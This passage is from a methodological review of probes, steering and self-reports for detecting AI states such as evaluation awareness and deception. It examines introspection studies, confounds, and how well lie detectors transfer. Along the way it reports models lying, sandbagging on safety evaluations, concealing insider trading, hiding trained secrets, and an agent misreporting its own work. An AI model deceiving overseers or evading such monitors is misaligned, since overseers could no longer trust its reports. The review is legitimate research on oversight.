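Other attempts to reproduce the result have had conflicting results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post, reports no successes by Lindsey's criteria across a range of layers and strengths, although Lederman and Mahowald got some correct names from the same model. The post cites Morris and Plunkett, who argued in 2025 that most tests cannot rule out "causal bypassing", in which an intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the internal state being reported. They consider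 Lindsey's concept injection the most effective test for ruling this out.

Another post, *Introspection or entropy*, asks whether injection merely distorts the output, which would also shift answers to unrelated factual questions. It argues that current open models do not meet Lindsey's requirements. The evidence is mixed. Lederman and Mahowald found that injection made "yes" *less* likely on simple questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain their results. A bias that depends on the wording of the prompt might explain part of them.

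In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from tampering with their input. They conclude that success on the injection task probably reflects a general ability to notice anomalies. Noticing an anomaly would still be a response to something in the activations, and Lindsey suggests an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism. But this ability would be of little use for checking a probe, because a model that notices only that something is odd can't confirm that the oddity is desperation or awareness of a test.

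*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) is the most recent overview, written for Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible consciousness and welfare of AI systems. Shiller reran the existing concept-injection setups on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. The analysis also covers models that deny having mental states because of what they have learned to say about being an AI. A model that strongly tends to deny them will have few false alarms, which makes it look accurate, but it will also fail to report injections that it has registered.

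Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and finds that the other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which generally undermines the case for it. This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that introspection is not a likely result of current training methods. Someone who thought it likely could accept the same experimental results and remain undecided.

Shiller also can't directly test the strongest candidates, because outsiders have no access to the activations of the leading companies' models. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models Lindsey tested, so failures in open models don't refute his result. But they weaken it, because similar behaviour in open models has simpler explanations. Shiller argues that researchers with access now have to show that their models are different. Running the prompts about hands and cows on those models would be an easy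 first test.

### When a self-report and a probe agree

If a probe gives a high score for evaluation awareness and the model reports that it suspects a test, the two may agree only because both respond to the same words in the prompt. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a standard that addresses this problem. Under it, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They had models reason about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, and found that models could appear to introspect without meeting this standard. For example, a model that infers a high temperature from its own erratic text is using only evidence available to any other reader.

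Researchers could apply the same standard to a probe by having a second model read the same conversation and guess the first model's probe score. If the first model's report is no closer to the score than this guess, its agreement with the probe is not evidence that it has access to its activations. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison for an earlier experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input matched the models' predictions, so that kind of agreement does not require access to the activations.

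A denial is even weaker evidence. Opus 4.1 correctly reported 20% of injections and had no false alarms in 100 trials, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At a 3% rate, if half of the trials have an injection, a correct report raises the probability of an injection from 50% to 87%, but any other answer lowers it only to 45%. Researchers don't know the equivalent rates for natural states such as doubt or suspicion. In *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a post about their paper, Kulveit's team reason that a model able to detect injected concepts should also have access to its natural activations. However, injections are abnormal, and a model might detect the abnormality without being able to report on its ordinary states.

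If a probe detects a state and the model denies it, the probe may be reading something else, such as the format of the prompt. The state may also be real but unavailable for report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that only a small part of the activation supports reports, in which case most of it could be unavailable. A third possibility is that the model denies the state out of habit. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction would help test whether the probe and the self-report are connected, especially if the results are compared with those from random pushes of the same size and from questions about other models. It would be good evidence of a connection if the self-report changed only for the probe's direction, and only when the question was about the model itself.

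A model might also conceal a state that it can report. Lindsey warns that better introspection could make concealment easier, and suggests that interpretability research may then need to provide "lie detectors" for self-reports. Researchers would then be using the activation measure to check the self-report, rather than the reverse, so they would need independent evidence of what the measure detects.

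## What else a classifier may be reading

To find out what a classifier detects, researchers have to rule out confounds, which are other differences between the groups that could explain its success by themselves. For example, if deceptive answers tend to be longer than honest ones, a classifier could separate them by length and appear to detect deception. Other common confounds are the questions' source dataset and the wording of the text. A flexible classifier can even do well on arbitrary labels.

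### One benchmark for each kind of reasoning

In the study of reasoning modes by Sahoo and colleagues, a probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, or chance, after a correction for format. This is a useful warning about confounds, although the data don't support the study's main conclusion. The study used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems, represented deduction (working out what must follow from given rules). ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, represented induction (generalising from examples). αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, represented abduction. In Qwen3-14B's activations, the three groups formed separate clusters with different numbers of dimensions, which could easily be mistaken for further evidence of three modes.

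However, each mode had its own benchmark, so the labels can't distinguish a probe that detects the mode from one that detects the benchmark. The perfect score suggests that the probe was detecting the benchmark. ARC questions call for a mixture of reasoning types, so a probe that tracked the reasoning should sometimes have predicted a different mode from the label. Truth probes have a similar problem when truth coincides with another property in their training data.

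To correct for format, Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to subtract whatever the benchmark, option count and response length could predict. They trained new probes on the residuals and concluded from the fall in accuracy that format explained the entire separation.

Accuracy would have fallen whatever the explanation. Suppose that each activation is a single number and the questions have these values:

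| Mode and benchmark | Activations | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, LogiQA | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Induction, ARC | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Abduction, αNLI | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |

Subtracting the averages makes the perfectly separate groups identical. This happens whether the averages differ because LogiQA has longer passages or because the model reasons deductively about LogiQA questions. Even a model with three distinct reasoning modes would give the same result.

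*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves a general version of this. If every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations. Regressing on the benchmark makes the averages almost exactly equal, so a fall to around chance was to be expected. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the label. For example, if one class has the values −1 and 1 and the other has only 0, their averages are equal but their absolute values differ. A nonlinear probe wouldn't settle the question here, though, because it could also be detecting the benchmark.

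Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may have removed genuine signal and suggest correcting only for option count and response length. That would remove less, but the benchmarks would still differ in subject and vocabulary. When they compared only the two benchmarks with four answer options, accuracy remained nearly perfect, which is consistent with either a genuine signal or these remaining differences. They also recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, with its thinking mode turned off, so a cognitive mode that develops only while the model works on a problem would not have appeared.

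One of the supporting figures seems to be wrong. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of answer options identified the mode 33.3% of the time, but it should have scored 66.7%. All 250 questions with two options are abductive, and the classifier could get half of the other 500 right by choosing deduction for all of them, which makes 500 correct answers out of 750. A classifier would score 33.3% if every question had the same number of options, so the option count may have been recorded incorrectly.

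Another result is stronger than the paper suggests. To test whether the model reasons differently on the three benchmarks, the paper compares each written solution with descriptions of the three modes. The closest description matched the intended mode 42.5% of the time. The paper calls this only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance and concludes that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. But with 750 solutions, chance predicts 250 matches with a standard deviation of √(750 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 13. The actual number is about 319, more than five standard deviations higher. If the comparison covered only the 645 questions the model answered correctly, the result would still be almost five standard deviations above chance.

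The solutions therefore differed between benchmarks, though this too could reflect subject matter. The match may also be low because the measure is crude. The description of deduction includes terms such as "modus ponens", the rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A", but a model can apply this rule without using textbook terms.

### Varying the format and the label separately

A better design includes every combination of format and label. Devbunova did this for evaluation awareness, using exam-style and casual prompts for both evaluation and ordinary use. The table shows the percentage of prompts in each group that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified as evaluation.

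| Prompts | Intended label | Trained on the first and third groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in exam format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe sorted all four groups by format. Length was not the reason, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the users' requests. Formality was not the reason either, because the probe still classified almost all the requests as ordinary use after they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same structure.

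Even when the probe is trained on all four groups, a prompt's source still predicts its label. All the ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and none of the evaluation prompts do. The test dialogues come from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning, and their opening lines contain little to suggest a test. A probe that classifies all of them as evaluation has probably learned what MuTual text looks like. Testing the probe on sources absent from its training data would show whether it had learned anything more general.

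For reasoning modes, researchers could write all the questions about the same subject and in the same layout. A deductive question might state that every lawn on a street gets watered at dawn and ask about one of them. An inductive question could describe nine wet lawns and ask about the tenth. An abductive question could describe a wet lawn beside a dry road and ask whether rain or a sprinkler wet it. The wording would still differ a little between modes, but much less than it does between a logic exam and a science quiz.

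### What random directions control for

Sahoo and colleagues tested steering on at most fifteen questions that the model had answered wrongly. They steered the model from the average activation for one mode towards the average for another. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, against 31.7% for twenty random pushes of the same size.

They calculated a p-value from the number of random directions that did at least as well as the real one:

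p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

N is the number of random directions, and k is the number that matched or beat the real direction. Adding one to each counts the real direction among the candidates, so p can never be zero. With N = 20, the reported p of 0.286 is 6/21, so five random directions did at least as well as the real one.

This is weak evidence that the direction has no effect, because the test could have detected only a very large one. With fifteen questions, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one question. The lowest possible p-value with twenty random directions is 1/21, or 0.048, so the real direction would have needed a larger effect than all of them to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

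A single random direction is an even weaker comparison, because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along one random direction lowered the "social" outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The learned direction had a much larger effect, but if its effect had been smaller, it could have been an artefact of the comparison.

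Outperforming many random directions is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B along a direction intended to reduce sycophancy and compared it with 960 substitute directions. Because vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, they scaled each one until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, as measured by KL divergence. The sycophancy direction had an average effect of 4.23 on their scale.

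| Substitute directions | Spread of cosines with the real direction | Effect at the 95th percentile | As strong as the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random, within the activations' eight main directions of variation | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Built from the same pairs with labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The random directions were nearly at right angles to the real one, as expected in 5,120 dimensions. The real direction outperformed them, which shows that the effect depends on the direction of the push. But a direction for agreement or politeness might outperform them too, so this result doesn't show that sycophancy is the right name for the direction. Random directions within the main directions of variation came much closer to the real direction's effect, so they are a harder test.

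Swapping labels can reproduce the direction it is supposed to replace, although it seems to be an even better control because it keeps the same texts and procedure but breaks the link to the concept. Suppose three contrast pairs have the differences (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0), which average to (4, 0). If we swap the labels of the third pair, the sum is (4, 1) + (4, −1) − (4, 0) = (4, 0), which is the original direction. Swapping the first pair instead gives (4, −2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original.

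Something similar happened in Qwen3-14B, where a quarter of the label-swapped directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The four that beat the real direction all had cosines above 0.80. The real direction narrowly failed this comparison, with an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01. Luo and colleagues reported it as a failure, as their preregistered rule required, but they recommend publishing the cosines alongside the p-value because readers might otherwise take the failure as evidence that unrelated directions work just as well.

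The same problem affects averages. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested 109 steering settings for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The learned directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random and label-shuffled directions had average effects near zero. This is good evidence that the increase isn't a general effect of disturbing the model. But shuffled directions would average near zero even if each was close to the real direction or its opposite, because the positive and negative effects would cancel. It is more informative to count how often the real direction beats individual shuffled ones. Raj sampled twenty shuffled directions per setting and treats those comparisons as descriptive, since twenty are too few for a reliable significance test.

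### Length and the KV cache

Some of the highest scores for detecting deception come from the KV cache. Edrington, Lyra and Watson claim that its geometry contains a signature of "cognitive mode". In more than 5,600 trials across 16 models, they tested for deception, confabulation, sycophancy and refusal, and report AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.995 within each model.

Their measures treat the stored keys as a table with one row per token. Singular value decomposition breaks the table into patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. One of the measures, spectral entropy, describes how evenly the total of the singular values is spread across the patterns. Every new token adds a row, so these measures can change with the length of the text, whatever the model is writing. A short refusal and a long explanation would probably give different measurements even if the model processed both in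 the same way.

Edrington and colleagues correct for length by fitting a straight line that predicts each measure from the number of tokens, then analysing the residuals. This assumes that the measure grows with length at the same rate in every group. Suppose the measure equals 10 + 0.1 × tokens for honest replies and 10 + 0.2 × tokens for deceptive ones. At 100 tokens, it is 20 for honest replies and 30 for deceptive ones. A shared slope of 0.15 subtracts 15 from both, leaving 5 and 15, so the gap of 10 remains. Separate slopes subtract 10 from the first and 20 from the second, leaving 10 in both groups.

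A related study, *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape*, found that this choice can decide the result. It tested system prompts ranging from neutral to a full character voice in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With a single slope, 9 of 16 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests, and the largest effect was very large (d = 2.83). With a separate slope for each group, every AUROC fell below 0.55.

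The deception scores depend on the same kind of single-slope correction, so they could have the same weakness, though the persona study didn't test deception. But allowing separate slopes can remove too much. In the example above, honest and deceptive replies of 100 tokens still have different values, so length alone can't explain the difference. If deception changes what each token adds to the cache, the effect will appear as a steeper slope, and a correction with separate slopes will delete it. Similarly, subtracting the benchmark's average in the reasoning study would have deleted any real difference between modes.

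Comparing texts of the same length avoids both problems. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) made such a comparison when testing whether text embeddings reveal the number of propositions in a text. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of propositions, higher than two of the three probes. When length was held constant statistically, token count's correlation fell to about zero, while the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. Controlling for length can therefore strengthen the case for a probe as well as weaken it.

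In the persona study, one measure still rose with the intensity of the persona (rank correlation 0.67). This was the kurtosis of the singular values, which reflects how far a few of them stand out from the rest. The measure subtracts the prompt's value, so it is less likely to reflect the instructions themselves. But the researchers found the effect only in the fourth stage of their analysis, after the earlier effects had disappeared and they had corrected an inconsistency in how they extracted the data. It needs confirmation on new data. A stronger persona also changes the words the model writes, which could alter the shape of the cache without any separate mode of processing.

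### Five styles of reasoning in Llama

Format, length and wording are all visible in the text, so a classifier given only the text is a good check on whether activations add anything. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, claims that internal activity carries a signal, independent of a topic's meaning, about how a model processes that topic. The post includes several of these text-only checks.

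In the main experiment, system prompts told Llama 3.2 3B to discuss simple subjects, such as how to ride a bike, in one of five reasoning styles: linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive or dialectical. All the prompts also asked for flowing prose, to make the texts look alike. A classifier received measurements of token probabilities, attention, the KV cache and the residual stream. On topics absent from its training data, it identified the style about 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

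Both precautions were worthwhile. In an earlier run with different styles and no control for format, the classifier reached 93%, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 91% from the text alone. Testing on new topics also prevents the classifier from succeeding by memorising subjects.

But a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 68% in the main experiment, so the internal measurements had almost no overall advantage. The author emphasises the Socratic style, where the internal measurements were right 65% of the time, word frequencies 45% and Opus 28%. There were eighteen Socratic texts, so these scores mean about twelve, eight and five correct answers. For the contrastive style, word frequencies scored 95% and the internal measurements 60%, because words such as "however" made the style easy to identify. Choosing the most favourable of five styles exaggerates the advantage of the internal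 measurements. The comparison with Opus is also uneven, because Opus had no labelled examples and the trained classifiers had many.

To address the near-tie with word frequencies, the author trained a small neural network to group examples by style before classifying them. Accuracy was then 78% with the internal measurements, 48% with text embeddings and 14% with word frequencies. The 14% suggests that the method failed, because an ordinary classifier had reached 68% using the same word frequencies. Training accuracy was 86 points higher than test accuracy, so the network had memorised the training texts. A fair comparison would use the best classifier for each kind of input, which on these figures gives 78% for the internal measurements and 68% for word frequencies. The difference could be a real advantage, but the samples are small.

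The author also tried to predict the internal measurements from the text. The median R² was −1.11, and it was negative for 363 of 366 measurements, which the author takes as confirmation that the two are independent. R² compares the errors of a prediction with the errors from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of the average)

A negative R² means only that the predictions were worse than guessing the average. If the true values are 4, 5 and 6 and the predictions are 6, 7 and 8, the predictions rise exactly in step with the true values, but each is too high by 2. Their total squared error is 12, compared with 2 for guessing the average, so R² is 1 − 12/2 = −5. An overfitted regression often makes errors like this on new topics. If the text and the measurements were unrelated, a well-tuned regression would learn to predict the average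 and give an R² near zero.

Further evidence for independence came from adding text embeddings to the internal measurements. The combined classifier corrected five errors and made four new ones, and McNemar's test gave p = 1.000. The test uses only the nine texts on which the two classifiers differed. Five to four is the most even split possible, and a significant result would have needed at least eight to one, so the test had little power to detect a modest improvement.

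More importantly, a lack of improvement is what we would expect if the two kinds of information overlapped completely. A second thermometer in the same room doesn't improve a weather forecast, because it gives the same reading as the first. The post also reports that texts with similar meanings tended to have similar internal measurements, with a correlation of 0.40. The author argues that independence appears only after the neural network removes the influence of topic, so the claim depends on the network that overfitted the word frequencies.

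The best control in the post is a prompt swap, in which the system prompt asked for Socratic reasoning but the user then asked for linear exposition. The model followed the user, and the classifier could not distinguish these replies from ordinary linear ones. This is evidence that the classifier was not just detecting the Socratic instruction in the KV cache. The author concludes that it tracked what the model was doing, but the latest instruction also asked for linear exposition and the finished text was linear, so either could also explain the result. Having the model reproduce identical text under different instructions would at least rule out the text as an explanation.

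A reader objected that the work could be described as training a classifier to distinguish prompts about X from prompts about Y, and saw no reason for such a classifier to find anything independent of meaning. The author replied by citing the new topics, the prompt swap and the low scores of the text-based methods. The new topics and the prompt swap do rule out simpler explanations. However, the text-based methods scored low on the Socratic style but not across the experiment as a whole, so the objection still applies to the claim of independence from meaning.

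*Structured but Silent* (2026) makes a better case that activations contain more than surface wording. Its probes identified the capabilities a query requires on three separate scales. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three right for 94.0% of queries, compared with 83–86% for text-only methods. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes scored 60.5% and the text-only methods 36–39%.

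Even so, the result may reflect the meaning of the text instead of a state of the model. The text-only methods were word counts, phrase counts and a sentence-embedding model, and an 8-billion-parameter language model should capture more of a query's meaning than these do. Researchers could test this by training a probe on a second language model's activations for the same text. If that probe predicted the first model's supposed state equally well, the signature would probably be a property of the text.

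### Probes that can learn anything

A classifier can also succeed because it is flexible enough to learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might always have tag 17, and "run" tag 4. The tags have no linguistic basis, so a classifier can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang compared this control task with predicting parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model.

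| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear and neural-network probes are similarly accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network does nearly as well on random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second.

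*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the control task. Each word in the control task always has the same tag, whereas in real part-of-speech tagging "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. Memorisation is the best strategy for the control task, so the two tasks may be too different to compare directly. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but doesn't show that it did so.

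Barez and colleagues still recommend selectivity in their 2026 survey and describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. For cognitive states, the random labels need to belong to something that appears in both the training and test data, such as a topic, an instruction or a benchmark. If every prompt gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new prompts, and every probe will look highly selective. In the study of reasoning modes, a researcher could rename the three benchmarks "red", "green" and "blue". The probe would still be 100% accurate on the new labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

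Networks with random weights are another useful baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found regions predictive of social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce similarly plausible findings in untrained networks. It proposes testing every finding against explicit alternative explanations and reporting the uncertainty.

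Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* why this problem can also affect linear probes. A linear probe on a single number x can't pick out values near zero, because its score can only rise or fall steadily with x. But if an untrained network happens to compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), a linear probe on these features can compute the score 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which peaks at zero. With enough random features, a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

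In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a linear probe on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the network had about 100 outputs. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to represent a property, or that the property is one of the main things its activations encode.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests:

- Reverse the probe, and measure how much of the variation in the activations the property can predict.
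- Check whether the directions along which the activations vary most are linear functions of the property.
- Train the probe under one set of conditions and test it under another.

In the simulation with 1,024 outputs, the hidden quantities predicted about 20% of the variation in the untrained network, 78% in a network trained without a penalty on large weights, and 99% in one trained with the penalty. Linear probes recovered the quantities almost perfectly in all three cases, so their accuracy did not reflect these differences.

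Real models were less extreme. In the image model DINOv3, a linear probe explained 88% of the variance in objects' positions, compared with 33% in the same model with random weights, or 66% with a better-tuned probe. Training had therefore added much readable information, though less than the 88% alone would suggest. The contrast was clearer in the reverse test, where positions predicted 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained one's. When the researchers changed the drawing style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one.

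These results come from image models and known physical quantities, so the figures may not apply to doubt or deception in a language model. A property can also be important despite a low score on the reverse test. For example, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, yet removing its most active directions made the model perform much worse on several tasks. The random-weight baseline is easier to apply to language models, and it is informative whatever share of the activations the property takes up.

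### A checklist of controls

Each of these controls addresses a different explanation, so a classifier that passes one still has to be tested with the others. All of them need enough examples for a failure to be informative.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset source | Use every label in every dataset, and test on datasets left out of training | Accuracy holds on the new datasets |
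| Format or instructions | Combine every label with several formats and wordings | Errors don't follow the format or wording |
| Length | Compare texts with the same number of tokens | The groups still differ |
| Difficulty | Compare different attempts at the same problem | The score still separates the attempts |
| Meaning of the text | Train good text-only classifiers and a probe on another model that reads the same text | The original model's activations predict the label better |
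| Flexible probe | Give arbitrary labels to topics or sources, and repeat the probe on a network with random weights | Accuracy is much lower in both cases |
| General disturbance from steering | Use at least 99 random directions, so that p can reach 0.01, and match their effects on unrelated text | The real direction has a larger effect than nearly all of them |
| Related concept | Steer with directions for similar concepts, and report their cosines with the real one | Only the real direction has the predicted effect |

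## Do truth and deception probes hold in new situations?

A probe can pass every control on its own dataset and still fail on other kinds of data. Researchers have tested this most for deception. A deception monitor would need to recognise lies that a capable model tells for its own reasons, but examples of such lies are missing, and the training examples mostly come from models that researchers told to lie.

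### False, believed false or meant to mislead

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, a model that writes the false statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would be lying if it represents Canberra as the capital, but making a mistake if it has learned that the capital is Sydney.

Intent to mislead is also different from falsehood. A model that writes a villain's lines produces falsehoods without trying to fool the user, and a model can mislead with true statements. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs, gave up on the removals, and reported only the additions.

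A probe's name doesn't always match the property in its training labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers present some probes as deception probes but train them to detect lies. Other probes learn only whether standalone statements are true, and they can perform poorly when the statements appear in a chat.

### The probe that later studies test

Most of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's training method. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inserted simple factual statements as the model's reply, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic probe to predict the instruction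 from the model's activations. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so an example might end at "The blue whale is the", before the statement had become true or false.

The tests on Llama 3.3 70B were very different from the training sentences about whales. They included concealing insider trading, underperforming on purpose in safety evaluations (sandbagging) and lying in a role-play. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 on these tests, which is a striking degree of transfer.

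The detection rate at a fixed threshold has replicated less well. The original study reported catching 96% of the role-play lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method scores each reply by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the honest replies. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

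The direction of the change is surprising, since averages vary less than single tokens and should allow a lower threshold. Differences in reply length could explain it. Suppose 98 honest replies have 200 tokens each and score 0, while two have 10 tokens each and score 1. Only 0.1% of the pooled tokens score 1, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is 0, and both short replies exceed it. The false-alarm rate across replies is then 2%, and lowering it to 1% requires a much higher threshold.

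### Results by kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same training method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.374 for lies under social pressure to 0.984 for a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the lie is about. But the honest and deceptive training examples contain the same statements and differ only in the instruction, so a probe that only detected the instruction would show the same pattern. The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, which counts against the conclusion.

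Each kind of deception may need its own probe. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for sixteen kinds, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but they made each choice after seeing the results. A single probe chosen on separate data reached 0.721.

Two other tests suggest that matching helps somewhat. When the researchers used half of a dataset to pick a probe, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random pick. On new examples written for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. A developer would still have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

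The type of lie in the training data also affects how well probes work on new datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture, and tested them on four other datasets. The best type to train on varied with the dataset and the layer, and the mixture was never the best.

Some tests of transfer are also easier than they look. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on instructed pairs and tested them on two of the original test sets. Four of five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, but the best score on the role-play set was 0.706. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples have identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, whereas in the role-play set the answers differ. A high score on AI Liar may therefore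 show only that the probe can recognise another instruction to lie.

The paper suggests that its model was too small to match the 0.964 that the original probe achieved on role-play in Llama 70B. Cooney and colleagues found some support for this when they tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detected instructed lies better in more capable models.

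Lies that come from training are harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, which suggests that it has learned more than a memorised denial. Across these models, the original type of probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. It had scored 0.85 on instructed lies in the same base models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

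Training may not be the reason for this drop, because the probe also performed at chance when the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its prompt. An unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make it fail. A second probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted secret but had a median of 0.65 across the trained models, so training does seem to make lies harder for that probe to detect.

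### One direction or a hundred

If deception had a single signature, a good probe should be able to learn it from almost any set of lies. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for deception in six open models in *Caught in the Act*. The models wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and linear probes classified each argument from its last token. Accuracy was at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% in those with 7 billion or more, and above 90% with reasoning training. The 90% figure needs confirmation because only one of the six was a larger reasoning model. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that writing a bad argument on request is true deception.

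They also counted how many directions carried the distinction. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to separate the two kinds of argument.
2. Remove its direction from all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until accuracy falls to chance.

This took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B.

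These counts depend on which directions the probes happen to use, so they don't measure the number of separate deception mechanisms. Suppose honest activations average (0, 0) and deceptive ones average (2, 2), with little spread. A first probe might use only the first coordinate. After that direction is removed, a second probe can use the second coordinate, so the method counts two directions. Removing the direction (1, 1), which joins the averages, would instead make the averages equal in one step. By the theorem in *LEACE*, no linear probe could then do better than one that ignores the activations.

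The result makes it hard to call any one direction *the* signature of deception, because dozens of directions at right angles to each other can all separate the same arguments. Some may reflect clumsy wording or weak evidence instead of an intent to mislead. We can't tell from success on the original dataset which directions will transfer.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether limiting a probe to better-chosen directions helps it transfer to new datasets. They trained probes on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B, then restricted them to a few of the 100 main directions along which the role-play activations vary. The table gives AUROCs on three other datasets. For "Best subset", they chose the directions using labelled examples from the new dataset but still learned the probe's weights from the role-play data.

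| New dataset | All activations | Best subset | Subset chosen from descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |
| Confirming or denying insider trading | 0.874 | Close to a probe trained on this dataset | Little room to improve |

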